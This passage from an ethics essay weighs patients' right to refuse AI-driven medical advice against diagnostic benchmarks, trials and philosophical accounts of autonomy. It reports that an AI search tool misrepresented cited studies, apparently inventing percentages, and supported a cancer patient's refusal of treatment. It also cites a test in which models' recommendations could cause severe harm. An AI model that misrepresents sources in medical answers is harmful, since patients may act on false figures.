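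The "4 times" in the headline compares MAI-DxO with doctors who had no reference materials and scored 22% on the journal cases. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, reports the fairer figure, that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as doctors. Even that is weak evidence about ordinary practice, since the journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that Microsoft compared the system with individual doctors instead of specialist teams, and that a simulation cannot show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans to study the system further at the same Boston hospital, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors who examine the patients independently.

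Scores like these depend heavily on the choice of cases. In another 2026 study listed in the *Nature Medicine* comment, doctors diagnosed 78.1% of simulated emergency cases correctly and an AI system 87.8%. The doctors probably scored much higher than the 46.8% in Microsoft's study in part because the simulated cases covered only eight diagnoses. Neither study's scores are general accuracy rates for emergency doctors or AI.

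A correct diagnosis also does not guarantee good advice. The same comment describes a test of 31 language models on 100 real cases that family doctors had referred to specialists. Depending on the model, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's score on medical knowledge only moderately predicted its safety. M3 Global Research describes another study, from 2026, in which models tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still possible.

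### Doctors who had AI and did not benefit

Giving doctors an accurate AI system does not always make them more accurate. The *Nature Medicine* comment lists three randomised trials that measured the performance of doctors without AI, doctors with AI, and the AI alone.

| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
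| Managing patients' care, 5 cases (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Listing the right diagnosis among ten, 302 hard cases (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first trial, of 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4 scored only two points higher than those who could not. They would have gained 18 points by copying its answers. Some may have asked it poor questions, and others presumably saw a good answer and preferred their own.

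These results are relevant to accuracy in disputed cases, because a doctor who overrules an AI system is refusing expert advice. The doctors in the first and third trials seem to have rejected, or never obtained, more good advice than bad. They had years of training, so there is little reason to assume that patients would be better at spotting a model's medical mistakes. Patients know more than a model about what they want, but none of these trials measured that. The first trial also used only six cases, and a doctor in a real clinic can check a doubtful suggestion by examining the patient again.

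### Joe Riley

Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, believed an AI tool that was wrong and refused his doctor's advice, which appears to have been right. In 2024 he learned that he had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often grows slowly. *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, says that his oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him in August of that year that it was time to start treatment. Riley wanted to think about it. He came back convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the leukaemia becomes a much more aggressive cancer, and that the treatment would make it worse.

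Marzbani found nothing in Riley's symptoms, blood tests or scans to suggest this. He did not know that Riley had been asking several AI tools about his cancer, including Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose and cites its sources. Riley knew that such tools make mistakes, and he often read the cited papers to check that they matched the answers. In the summer of 2025 his son Ben, who writes a newsletter about the limits of AI, read Riley's medical records and found a note from Marzbani that "the window of treatment may close the longer he postpones". Ben also found that his father had sent Marzbani a Perplexity report to justify refusing treatment.

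Ben Riley emailed two of the researchers whose work the report cited. One of them, David Bond, could not recognise his own study in the summary and thought some of the percentages were invented. Both advised Joe to listen to his oncologist. In his essay *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Ben writes that he passed this on and got no reply. Several months later, when he was much sicker, Joe agreed to the treatment. It quickly brought down his white blood cell count, but by then he was too frail to take more than a few infusions without a break. He died shortly before Christmas, and leukaemia was one of the official causes of death.

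"I don't think AI killed my father," Ben writes. He thinks that without AI his father, Joe Riley, might well have found other research to support a refusal, because Joe was afraid of hospitals. Decades of illness that doctors never explained had also made Joe sceptical of them. He had lung cancer and kidney disease as well, so nobody can say how long he would have lived if he had started treatment in August 2024.

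Nobody overrode Riley's refusal, which is what the autonomy rationale requires. But the refusal expressed his values less clearly than Ms B's did. He thought that the treatment would shorten his life, so he and Marzbani may have wanted the same thing and disagreed only about how to get it. It would have been useful to ask him whether he would accept the treatment if he did not have Richter's transformation. If he had said yes, his refusal depended on a factual mistake, and better information might have ended it. If he had said no because he dreaded hospitals, that dread, more than the AI report, was his reason for refusing.

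His case also shows a gap in the benchmarks, which measure how well a model does when researchers give it an accurate case record and grade its answer. They do not test how it serves a frightened man who asks a search tool about a disease he already suspects he has, and who reads the answer as a scientist would read a paper outside their field. A system could score 99% on the benchmark and still harm someone in that situation.

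### What it would take to show that an adviser is almost never wrong

Suppose a much better system has advised *n* patients and nobody has found a mistake. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* for small error rates. We would therefore need about 30,000 cases without a mistake before we could trust the system, at this confidence level, to be wrong less than once in 10,000.

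If o1 had been right about all 76 emergency patients, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 4%, or one error in 25 cases. A perfect score on all 629 of Microsoft's cases would have lowered the bound to about one in 210. Getting the bound below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error. One error raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and two raise it to about 63,000. A system that errs once in 20,000 cases is good enough but has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without an error, so researchers would need to plan for a considerably larger test.

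A trial of that size is expensive but possible, since big hospitals see more patients than that every year. To justify overriding refusals, though, the trial would have to consist of cases where patients refused the system's advice. If 2% of patients refuse, the system has to advise 1.5 million people to produce 30,000 refusals. Accuracy across all patients is no substitute, because errors may be more common among those who refuse. If a system errs once in 10,000 cases overall, but half of its errors fall among the 2% who refuse, it is wrong about one refuser in 400.

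#### Patients and models change

The calculation assumes that future patients will resemble the ones in the test. A system that made no mistakes in Boston may make some in a rural clinic where fewer people have had a scan, or during an outbreak of a disease that did not exist when the system was trained. Its error rate for a particular disease may also be higher than its average. If only 100 of the 30,000 patients have a particular rare disease, a perfect record rules out only error rates above about 3% for that disease. People with rare diseases may be especially likely to refuse the system's advice, because standard advice has failed them before.

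AI systems also change. OpenAI had replaced o1 with newer models before *Science* published o1's results. A clean record for one version does not guarantee one for the next, which may have new faults even if it is better on average. Developers could freeze a version and keep testing it, but patients would then have to use it even when a better one was available.

#### Nobody is sure of the correct answer

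Researchers can count a system's errors only if they know the right answers. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, two doctors graded the model's diagnoses for 143 published cases on a scale from zero to five. They gave the same score in 84% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Many of the disagreements may have been small, but a measure this rough cannot detect an error rate of one in 10,000.

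If one reference diagnosis in 100 is wrong, a perfect adviser tested on 30,000 cases would seem to have made 300 mistakes. An adviser trained on doctors' records might reproduce the doctors' mistakes and have them marked correct. Halsted's followers, for example, would have marked a system correct whenever it recommended a radical mastectomy.

A later result sometimes proves a medical judgment right or wrong, as when a biopsy shows whether a lump was cancer. For judgments like that, a long enough test with careful follow-up could show that a system is almost never wrong.

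#### The result of the other choice is missing

Advice about treatment is harder to check than a diagnosis because we see only the result of the option the patient chose. After an operation, we never learn what would have happened without it. When a patient refuses treatment, we never learn what the recommended treatment would have done. Joe Riley's son, for example, will never know whether earlier treatment would have saved his father.

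Randomised trials solve this problem for groups but not for individuals. Suppose that in a very large trial, 90 of every 100 patients survive with a treatment and 70 of every 100 survive without it. The treatment clearly does good on balance, but the results are consistent with it saving 20 people in every 100 and killing nobody, or saving 30 and killing 10 who would otherwise have lived. An adviser that recommended it to all 100 would have made no fatal mistakes in the first case and 10 in the second, and the trial alone would not show which had happened.

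Researchers could narrow the gap by finding out which kinds of patient benefit, as they did with the genetic changes that predict a response to some lung cancer drugs, but they would still be comparing groups, though smaller ones. It is harder to establish whether advice is right by the patient's own standards than whether it helps her survive, because someone also has to know how she would have felt about a life she never led.

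Researchers could therefore show that a system is nearly infallible on a narrow diagnostic question if a later test can answer it, the population is stable and the system does not change. They probably could not show this for the advice "you should have this treatment". Evidence from many trials, combined with a good theory of the disease, could still justify great confidence in that advice, but the confidence would rest on a chain of inferences rather than a count of 30,000 correct individual decisions.

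### Ploug and Holm's right to withdraw

Some people do not want AI involved in their care at all. In 2020 the ethicists Ploug and Holm argued on three grounds that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. First, physicians help patients form their preferences and values and act on them. Second, AI systems may be biased, and people often cannot see how the systems reach their conclusions. Third, patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to society if health care comes to depend on it.

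Of the grounds for refusing medical AI, bias is the easiest to classify. If a system misses more skin cancers in dark skin because its developers trained it mostly on pictures of light skin, a patient with dark skin has a good reason to ask for a dermatologist. This is the fallibility rationale applied to a group. It no longer holds once developers fix the problem and someone checks the results separately for each group, with enough patients in each.

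The opacity of medical AI supports both the error rationale and the autonomy rationale. A doctor who can follow the reasoning behind a diagnosis has a chance to catch a mistake, though this matters less as mistakes become rarer. A patient may also want the reasons so that she can decide for herself. Suppose a system recommends hand surgery to a pianist but cannot show whether it gave more weight to her pain or her grip. She cannot tell whether it accounted for what she cares about. If it is almost never wrong about her priorities either, she can safely follow its recommendation, but she still may not want to make a decision about her own hand without knowing the reasons. Greater accuracy would resolve every objection here except this last one, which a system could resolve by explaining its recommendations well.

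The ground about preferences and values is largely a claim about who best helps a patient decide, although it resembles the autonomy rationale because it concerns how she comes to decide for herself. Good doctors draw out what a patient wants, as the medical student did with Dax Cowart, but other doctors have seven minutes and a full waiting room. An AI system with unlimited patience might draw this out better than a hurried doctor, and the ground would then count in favour of AI. Some patients would still want to talk such things over with another human being, whether or not that conversation produced the better decision.

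Concerns about society do not fit either rationale neatly. A patient might worry that doctors will lose skills they no longer practise, or that a few companies will control everyone's health care. An accurate diagnosis would not remove this worry and might even increase it, because hospitals will depend most on the systems that work best. The worry resembles Mill's concern about power more than his concern about mistakes. But one patient's refusal is a weak way to prevent these harms, since it does almost nothing to preserve doctors' skills or break up a monopoly. It is easier to defend on grounds of autonomy, as conscientious objection by someone who does not want to take part in a change she thinks is bad.

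### De Miguel Beriain's reply

De Miguel Beriain agrees that patients should have this right but rejects Ploug and Holm's reasons for it. In *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), he argues that if the right protects patients' rational interests, somebody has to decide whose interests are rational, and that would mean judging each patient's ideology or religion. He would base the right on social pluralism and individual autonomy instead.

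His objection is strongest against the ground about society. One patient might refuse AI because she has read about monopolies, and another because his church teaches that machines must not judge the body. If only rational concerns count, a hospital would have to accept the first refusal but could reject the second. English law does not require patients to justify refusing an operation, so it would be odd to require more of patients who refuse a computer program. The objection is weaker against the ground about bias, because a hospital can check whether a system performs worse for some patients without asking what anyone believes.

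De Miguel Beriain's basis for the right does not expire as AI improves. His limits on it are another matter. He would restrict the right in three circumstances:

- when respecting it would conflict with a physician's obligation not to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment
- when it would cost too much
- when it would deprive other patients of adequate health care.

All three are likely to apply more often as AI gets better. Today a doctor who works without AI is giving ordinary care. If AI systems were right in 99% of cases and unaided doctors in 80%, a doctor might reasonably think that diagnosing a patient without AI was careless and broke the obligation to avoid unnecessary harm. Costs would rise because hospitals would have to keep doctors practiced in unaided diagnosis when few patients still wanted it.

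The right to refuse medical AI could affect other patients. Suppose a doctor needs 16 minutes for each patient with AI and 24 minutes without it. Two patients who refuse AI then take up an extra 16 minutes, so one other person does not get an appointment. This would not matter in a clinic with spare time, but in one with a six-month waiting list, their refusal would delay an appointment for someone who might have cancer.

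A right to refuse expert advice can rest entirely on autonomy and still shrink as experts improve, because the burden of honoring it depends on how good the refused advice is. A hospital might ask patients who refuse AI to wait longer or pay the difference. That would be fair to other patients, but it would leave poor patients with very little of the right.

### Refusing AI and refusing the treatment it recommends

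The right to refuse treatment does not shrink in the same way. A woman whose hospital uses AI to read mammograms might ask for a radiologist to read hers without it. Her request is about how the hospital arrives at its advice, and someone has to spend time meeting it. If the hospital declines, nobody has touched her against her will, and she can accept the AI reading or go elsewhere.

Now suppose she lets the system read the mammogram, it finds cancer, and she refuses the operation. This time she asks only that the surgeon not operate. Other patients lose nothing, since her place in the operating theatre goes to someone else. None of de Miguel Beriain's limits gives anyone a reason to operate on her, because the obligation to avoid unnecessary harm does not permit surgery on an unwilling adult. The refusal right protects her here whether the advice came from a radiologist, a computer or both.

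A country could therefore require AI for every diagnosis and still let every competent adult refuse any treatment. It could also let patients choose a human doctor but require them to follow that doctor's recommendations. The first arrangement would help Ms B far more, and probably most people who care about deciding for themselves. Neither would have helped Joe Riley much, since he sought AI advice and freely used his right to refuse treatment.

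The two kinds of refusal can still affect each other. Someone who distrusts AI may refuse an operation only because an AI system recommended it. She might accept if a human radiologist looked at the same scan and agreed. Paying for the radiologist's time could then save her life and, unlike forcing her to have the operation, respect her choice. Hospitals have good reason to offer this second reading while there are still radiologists who can read a scan on their own.

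Patients could also claim a right to know, which is weaker than a right to withdraw. A patient cannot object to an AI system if nobody tells her about it. Telling her requires almost no resources and takes nothing from other patients, so de Miguel Beriain's limits hardly apply to this right.

### Algorithmic paternalism

Even a patient who is free to refuse advice may receive advice based on someone else's values. Some ethicists worried that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, might disregard what individual patients wanted. A system that ranks treatments for early prostate cancer by how long patients live afterwards, for example, might put surgery first. A man who would accept a slightly higher risk of dying to avoid incontinence might prefer the third treatment on the list, but he would see it listed as the third best.

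The man can reply that the system is wrong about him, so his objection is a form of the fallibility rationale. Developers can fix the error by having him state what he cares about before the system ranks any treatments, and Sunstein hopes Choice Engines will work this way. Defenders of medical AI also point out that giving advice is different from making the decision, since somebody still has to act on the list of treatments.

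That is true, but the distinction can become slight in practice. If the insurer pays only for the treatment at the top of the list, the man can refuse surgery but cannot get the radiation he wanted. The same happens if his doctor never mentions the other treatments. No one has overridden him, and a more accurate ranking would not restore his choice. The remedy is rules for insurers and doctors, such as a duty to disclose reasonable alternatives.

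### Whether doctors must follow AI

Doctors may come under pressure to follow AI before patients do. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did and that opinion has a logical basis. The second condition comes from a 1997 case and lets judges find that a whole body of medical opinion is out of date. In 2019, some legal scholars predicted that once machines were demonstrably better at diagnosis, malpractice law would require doctors to use them in certain fields.

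Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors have a duty to use or rely on a statistically superior AI system only if the responsible institutions have endorsed it and it is transparent enough for doctors to make an informed judgment. She distinguishes two kinds of transparency. Before adopting a system, a hospital needs to know, for example, how it performs and for which patients. Once the system is in use, each recommendation needs enough explanation for a doctor to judge whether it fits the patient.

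Part of Berz's argument depends on the possibility of error. She notes that a system's reliability in real clinics is uncertain and that good overall results can hide systematic harm to minorities. Better testing could remove both objections. Her more basic claim is that the legal standard is what a reasonable human being could understand and act on, and an opaque system would fail it however accurate it was.

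That claim is open to doubt. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. Suppose good trials showed that an opaque system saved ten more lives per 1,000 patients than doctors did without it. A doctor who ignored it would have trouble showing that her decision had a logical basis, and the family of a patient who died might ask why she needed an explanation of the software's advice when doctors had prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked. The best answer is that a drug trial measures the drug's average effect, and the doctor then uses her judgment about the exceptions. If a system is supposed to have accounted for the exceptions already, she needs some way to check whether it has.

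A doctor's duty to follow AI would not bind the patient. Berz describes informed consent as enabling patients to act for themselves. A doctor required to recommend whatever the AI recommended would still have to explain the risks and alternatives and accept a refusal. The doctor could be negligent for failing to recommend an operation, but liable for battery if she performed it without consent.

However, the duty would make it harder for patients to get independent advice. A woman who doubts a diagnosis can now ask another doctor, who may see something the first one missed. If every doctor had to follow the same system, the second opinion would repeat the first, as it usually did with the radical mastectomy. This agreement would usually mean the advice was good if the system was accurate. But when the system was wrong, no doctor would be free to say so, and the patient's own refusal would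 be the only check left.

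## A test case: an adviser that is almost never wrong

When every doctor follows the same AI system, a patient's refusal may be the last check on its mistakes, which is a good reason to protect refusals for as long as it makes mistakes. Suppose the system is almost never wrong. It predicts that an operation would give a 52-year-old translator with a failing heart valve about 25 more years, and that without it she will die within two years. She understands and believes this, is plainly competent, and has no dependants. She refuses because her mother spent five months recovering from a similar operation and she does not want to go through that.

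There could be two kinds of near-infallible adviser. An *outcome adviser* is almost always right about what will happen to her, including how long she will live and how much pain she will have. A *values adviser* is also almost always right about what is best for her by her own values. Its advice accounts for how much she would mind the five months, what she would do with the 25 years, and how much it matters to her to make the decision herself. Nobody could verify a values adviser today, but supposing that one exists removes expert error from the case and isolates any other reasons to respect her refusal.

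### The override as a sum

The fallibility rationale compares the good an override does when the adviser is right with the harm it does when the adviser is wrong. Let r be the adviser's accuracy in disputed cases. G is how much better off the operation leaves the patient if the advice is right, after subtracting the burdens that even a willing patient would bear. H is how much worse off it leaves her if the advice is wrong. K is the cost of compulsion itself, such as the fear, the physical restraint and the other patients who stay away from hospital because they have heard about it. Overriding her refusal pays if

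rG > (1 − r)H + K.

The two sides are equal when accuracy is (H + K)/(G + H). If G and H are both 100 and K is 20, that is 120/200, or 0.6. The table shows the average net gain per patient at different levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy in disputed cases | Net gain from overriding |
|---|---|
| 50% | −20 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 75% | 30 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 99% | 78 |
| 99.9% | 79.8 |

Most of the gain comes long before the adviser is nearly infallible. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 1.8, while an adviser that is right in 75% of disputed cases already produces a gain of 30. On these figures, it is hard to defend refusal by the chance of error alone, even when the adviser is a good doctor. This calculation isn't used to override patients' refusals today partly because nobody knows r, and experts' own estimates of it can be as wrong as Halsted's followers were.

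If a wrong override does 100 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to about 99.2%. A good doctor would fall short of it, but the near-infallible adviser would still meet it.

Accuracy cannot make up for a small benefit, though. Even if r is 1, overriding a refusal is worthwhile only if G is greater than K. In the statin example, about 48 people had to start statins promptly to prevent one heart attack or stroke. If preventing one is worth 1,000, the average gain is about 21, and the harm of forcing someone to swallow a pill every day for ten years is surely greater than that. But an adviser that was accurate about individuals could pick out the one woman in 48 whose stroke the pills would prevent. G is 1,000 for her, so a personal prediction could justify compulsion where the group average would not.

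### Why better forecasts can make refusals more reliable

The outcome adviser may be right 999 times in 1,000 about how long the translator will live, but that accuracy is not r, because someone still has to judge whether 25 years are worth five months of illness to her. She has heard the forecast, believes it and has refused, which is fairly good evidence that the years are not worth it to her.

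Suppose the system recommends an operation to 1,000 people, and the operation is best by their own values for 990 of them. At first, 40 of the 990 refuse because they doubt the forecast. The ten for whom the operation isn't best also refuse, because they would rather not have it. The system is right about 40 of the 50 refusers, or 80%, and overriding them produces an average net gain of 40. After a few years of reliable forecasts, 35 of the 40 doubters accept, and five still refuse in a panic. The system is now right about only five of the 15 refusers, and overriding them does an average net harm of 53.

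The case for compulsion no longer holds, even though the forecasts have improved, because people who agree about the facts refuse only when they disagree about what matters. This depends on the doubters coming to believe the forecasts. If faith or hope keeps all 40 of them from doing so, accuracy in disputed cases stays at 80%. Still, the fallibility rationale can apply even when an outcome adviser predicts almost perfectly, and it best protects the people who accept its forecasts.

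A values adviser has no such blind spot. By stipulation, it is right in 99.9% of disputed cases, including those in which a well-informed patient has thought hard before refusing. But even if having the operation is the best choice for the translator to make, being forced to have it could be the worst thing that could happen to her. The adviser therefore has to judge whether she would be better off, by her own values, if doctors operated against her will. If it says yes, and such answers are right 999 times in 1,000, overriding her produces an expected gain of 79.8.

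### What could still block the override

Someone has to carry out the adviser's instructions, and that person may have other aims. Suppose one override in 20 happens because a hospital wanted the fee, regardless of the advice, and each of these does the patient 100 units of harm. The average gain falls from 79.8 to 69.8, and misuse would have to account for about 40% of overrides to reduce it to zero. If officials instead use forced treatment to silence their critics, and each case does 1,000 units of harm, misuse in just over 7% of overrides would eliminate the gain.

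A more accurate adviser would not lower these percentages, so Mill's worry about power remains even if better advice removes his worry about knowledge. But courts could compare every order with the adviser's recorded advice, which would make crude abuse easier to catch than when one doctor's opinion is the only evidence. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to deny the power to a corrupt government, but in a country with honest courts it supports close oversight of the hospital and might not be enough to spare the translator her operation.

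An adviser that is wrong once in 1,000 times might make scattered mistakes, or there might be a one in 1,000 chance that it is wrong about heart valves for everybody. The expected harm is the same, but the shared mistake is much harder to notice unless some people refuse the operation and can be compared with those who had it.

Suppose the system advises 50,000 people a year to have the operation and 1,000 of them refuse. Getting that information by leaving the 1,000 alone means forgoing a gain of 79,800 units. If the operation is a mistake for everyone, it does 5 million units of harm a year. The chance of this is one in 1,000, so finding out saves an expected 5,000 units for each further year the mistake would have lasted. If it would have lasted another 20 years, the expected saving is about 100,000 units, so leaving one year's refusers alone is worthwhile. After that year the answer is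 known, so the argument doesn't justify leaving later refusers alone.

We would also learn more from a randomised trial than from watching refusers, because refusers differ from other patients. Valuing the translator as part of a comparison group is an odd way to protect her, because the same argument would justify withholding the operation from someone who wanted it.

She also cannot check the advice. She can look up the adviser's public record, but that record is only as good as the judgments of whoever scored it. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the record is worthless and that the adviser does no better than a coin toss when people refuse. The expected gain from overriding refusals is still 69.8. It would fall to zero only if the chance of a worthless record rose to about 80%.

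In 2026, it would be reasonable to have that much doubt about any system that claimed to know what was best for a patient, but not in this case, where we suppose that everyone has good grounds to trust the adviser. The translator might still complain that she has to submit to something she cannot argue with, but that complaint is not about the risk of error.

### Waldron's right to do wrong

The autonomy rationale can protect the translator now only if it explains why she may refuse even though refusing is a mistake. In 1981 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that people sometimes have a right to do what is morally wrong. *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses* (Wright 2009) describes his examples, which include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity and a man who is rude in a railway carriage. Other people may criticise these men but may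 not stop them.

Waldron holds that a right covers a range of choices that matter to how someone defines her life, including bad ones. He thinks that without the bad ones, people could only do their duty and choose between trivial alternatives. Muñoz, in *The Right to Do Wrong*, gives the example of choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. A right to choose only what is best for oneself would leave similarly little choice to someone with a values adviser. The translator could choose between two equally good surgeons, but whenever one option was better, the adviser would know which, and the translator would have to take it.

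Waldron's examples are moral wrongs, whereas refusing an operation may be merely unwise. The translator's claim should therefore be easier to defend, since her mistake mainly harms her, while the lottery winner's meanness leaves other people worse off.

Wright notes that the argument doesn't explain why, if rights exist to help people direct their own lives, we shouldn't decide case by case whether interfering would help a person do so. He answers that human observers are too fallible and too biased to judge, so general rights work better in the long run. This makes his defence of the right to do wrong a version of the fallibility rationale. He allows that an omniscient, benevolent God might know exactly when to interfere. A values adviser comes close to that, so the defence fails in the case where the translator needs it.

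Wright also defends refusal by arguing that others may restrict a person's choice only if they can justify the restriction to her, and that they cannot do so by saying her choice is wrong if she does not know that it is. This would protect a patient who doubts the values adviser, but not one who believes it and refuses anyway because she is afraid. Capacity law tends to favour the patient who believes the adviser, because courts can treat disbelief as evidence of incapacity.

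Some philosophers doubt that autonomy needs a right to do wrong. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, argues that people can develop their characters by choosing among permissible options, provided that the options differ enough. Bolinger explains the intuition behind Waldron's examples by a principle of caution. If caution alone explains the intuition, the intuition should weaken as mistakes become rarer.

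Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes, suggests that making the right choice is less valuable if the person could not have made the wrong one. This is true of the lottery winner, because a forced donation is not generous, but less true of surgery, because a new heart valve works just as well in someone who never agreed to it.

Waldron establishes that "she is making a mistake" and "others may stop her" are separate claims. But if the translator's right to refuse advice rests on how well it serves her life, the right is vulnerable to an adviser that knows when it serves her badly, so she needs a right with a different basis.

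### Feinberg's personal sovereignty

Feinberg's (1983) *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* models a person's authority over herself on a country's authority over its territory. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty, though less seriously than a squadron of fighter jets over its capital. Being small and convenient does not excuse the intrusion. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a competent woman against her will violates her authority over her body, however minor or helpful the operation is.

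Feinberg describes four ways to relate a person's right to decide to her own good, and a values adviser affects each of them differently.

- *The right is derived from her good.* She may decide for herself only because, and only as far as, this makes her life go better. The adviser knows when it does not, so the translator loses her right.
- *The right always matches her good.* Whatever harm she does herself, interference would do more. Feinberg thinks that Mill was tempted by this view but could not show that it holds in every case. The adviser has found a case in which it does not.
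- *The right is sovereign.* It is as basic as her good and takes priority over it. The adviser's accuracy makes no difference.
- *The right and her good are balanced.* Neither automatically comes first, so the adviser's advice counts against the right and may outweigh it.

Feinberg prefers the sovereign view, because the life a person risks belongs to her "and to no one else". A hard-working bachelor who drinks himself to sleep every night may sadden his colleagues, but Feinberg thinks their sadness does not make his drinking a public matter, just as it would be preposterous for one country to invade another out of sadness for its people. The translator's friends will grieve too, but on his view their grief does not entitle them to have her treated.

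Countries may sometimes intervene to stop a government from exterminating its own people, and someone could argue that the surgeon is likewise protecting the woman the translator would have been at 70. Feinberg replies to such arguments that the parts of a country are people with rights of their own, whereas a person's organs and desires are not. He does not discuss later stages of a life in that passage, but his reply seems to extend to them, because the 70-year-old would be the same person who made the decision at 52. Philosophers who think that identity over time is a matter of degree would find this less convincing.

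The bigger difficulty is that Feinberg does not prove that people are sovereign. He says no proof is possible and hopes readers will recognise the doctrine in their attitudes, especially towards themselves. Many will, but a reader who thinks about a stranger's death instead of her own body may not.

### Scanlon's three values of choice

In *The Significance of Choice*, the text of lectures he gave in 1986, Scanlon (2024) starts from the reasons people have for wanting things to depend on their choices. He divides these reasons into three kinds, which can overlap.

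Choice has *predictive* value when choosing for oneself is a good way to get what one will like. A diner who knows the cuisine does well to order for himself, but in an unfamiliar restaurant he may eat better if a friend who knows the food orders. Choice has *demonstrative* value when the result is meant to express something about the chooser. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose better, because it would then reflect his feelings and attention. Choice has *symbolic* value when people are normally expected to decide for themselves, so that being denied the choice would mark someone as less competent than others.

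The values adviser removes the predictive value of the translator's choice, because it is like a friend who always orders the right dish for her. Her choice keeps its demonstrative value, since how she faces a serious illness expresses what she cares about. Scanlon says that he feels more strongly about making the decisions that shape his life than about choosing his furniture. The symbolic value depends on how the law treats everyone else. If doctors may override anyone the adviser judges to be mistaken, a forced operation does not single her out as incompetent.

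Scanlon thinks a law restricting people for their own good is likely to seem justified under four conditions: people risk a very serious loss, their own choices are a poor way to avoid it, they lose little demonstrative value under the law, and the tendency to choose badly is so widespread that the law treats no group as inferior. The translator's case could meet every condition except the one about demonstrative value, and people disagree about how much of that value a decision has. Scanlon finds the freedom to leave a seat belt undone trivial, but others resent even the buzzer that reminds them to fasten it.

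This account explains well why people care about choosing, but it gives the translator little protection, because the values adviser has already counted her wish to decide for herself. The value of choice to her is included in G or K, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Autonomy can change the result only if it matters for some reason beyond making her life go well.

### Whether a true judgment can be an insult

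Philosophers in another tradition focus on how an override affects the relationship between the people involved. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, discusses two influential versions of this view. Seana Shiffrin describes paternalism as intruding on a person's agency and insulting it, because the paternalist substitutes her judgment for his on a matter that is his to decide. Jonathan Quong emphasises that the paternalist judges the other person's abilities negatively and so treats him as an inferior.

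If enforcing expert advice is insulting because it implies a false belief that the patient is less able, the insult disappears when the adviser is almost never wrong. The translator is in fact less able than the adviser to judge what would be best for her, and so is everybody else. Her surgeon would be in the same position if he fell ill, so enforcing the advice need not rank one person above another. It would, however, if hospitals used the power selectively. A rule applied only to patients like the women in the 1987 survey of court-ordered treatment in pregnancy would be an insult even if every prediction behind it came true.

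In *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, Volberg (2015) objects that Quong's account makes impossible demands if paternalism is a wrong that people have a duty to reduce. A values adviser would make this problem harder to avoid, because anyone who trusted it would have to believe that many other people were choosing badly. It seems more reasonable to object to how someone acts on such a belief than to the belief itself.

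Suppose a chess grandmaster sees that a beginner is about to lose her queen and moves it for her. He is right about her play, and his move is better than hers would have been, but she can still object that it was her game. Cholbi makes a similar distinction when he says that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, rather than intruding on their agency because it insults them. If Cholbi is right, the grandmaster's correct judgment of her play does not excuse making the move for her.

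Critics can object that an ability that works badly doesn't deserve much respect. Cholbi answers that any ability to reason can go wrong, so respecting it only when it works perfectly would not be respecting it at all. He draws on Daniel Groll, who holds that a competent person's will determines what should be done, instead of being weighed against her welfare. He also uses Ian Carter's idea of *opacity respect*, which holds that once we know someone is competent enough to run her own life, we should not let further evidence about how well she reasons affect how we treat her. Judges do something similar when they disregard hearsay.

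This explains why the adviser's better record need not count against the translator. But it protects only people above the minimum level of competence, and a court could raise that level. *The Duty Against Paternalism* avoids the problem by making freedom the ideal instead of autonomy. It points out that even children and people who lack capacity can be free, and argues that their freedom is worth protecting even when their choices are defective. Patients would then keep their protection however good the adviser became. But a delirious man who pulls out his drip would also have a claim to be left alone, and few people would want a hospital to honour it.

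Cholbi does not treat the objection to paternalism as absolute. He considers it worst to interfere with someone's power to recognise what is worth pursuing, less bad to interfere with her power to weigh her aims, and least bad to interfere with how she carries out her decisions. An adviser that imposed longer life on someone who did not value it would therefore be doing something worse than one that served her own aims. So the better the adviser knows the translator's values, the less Cholbi's objection protects her, although forcing surgery on her would still be a serious wrong of another kind, because it is violence.

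### Sarah Conly's case against autonomy

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) argues that autonomy is not worth the harm it allows. She calls leaving people to suffer for their mistakes in the name of respect "a justification for inhumanity". Drawing on research in psychology and behavioural economics, she argues that people regularly fail to get what they themselves want. They smoke and later wish they had never started, and they save too little for the retirement they would like. Education and warnings help only a little, so she would ban cigarettes and require people to save more.

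Conly imagines a man about to drink antifreeze that he thinks is a sports drink. If he did not believe her warning, she would grab his arm. She thinks many ordinary choices are mistakes of the same kind. She doubts that there is a clear line between informed and uninformed choices, though other philosophers try to draw one. A motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may know the statistics and still not appreciate what a brain injury would be like.

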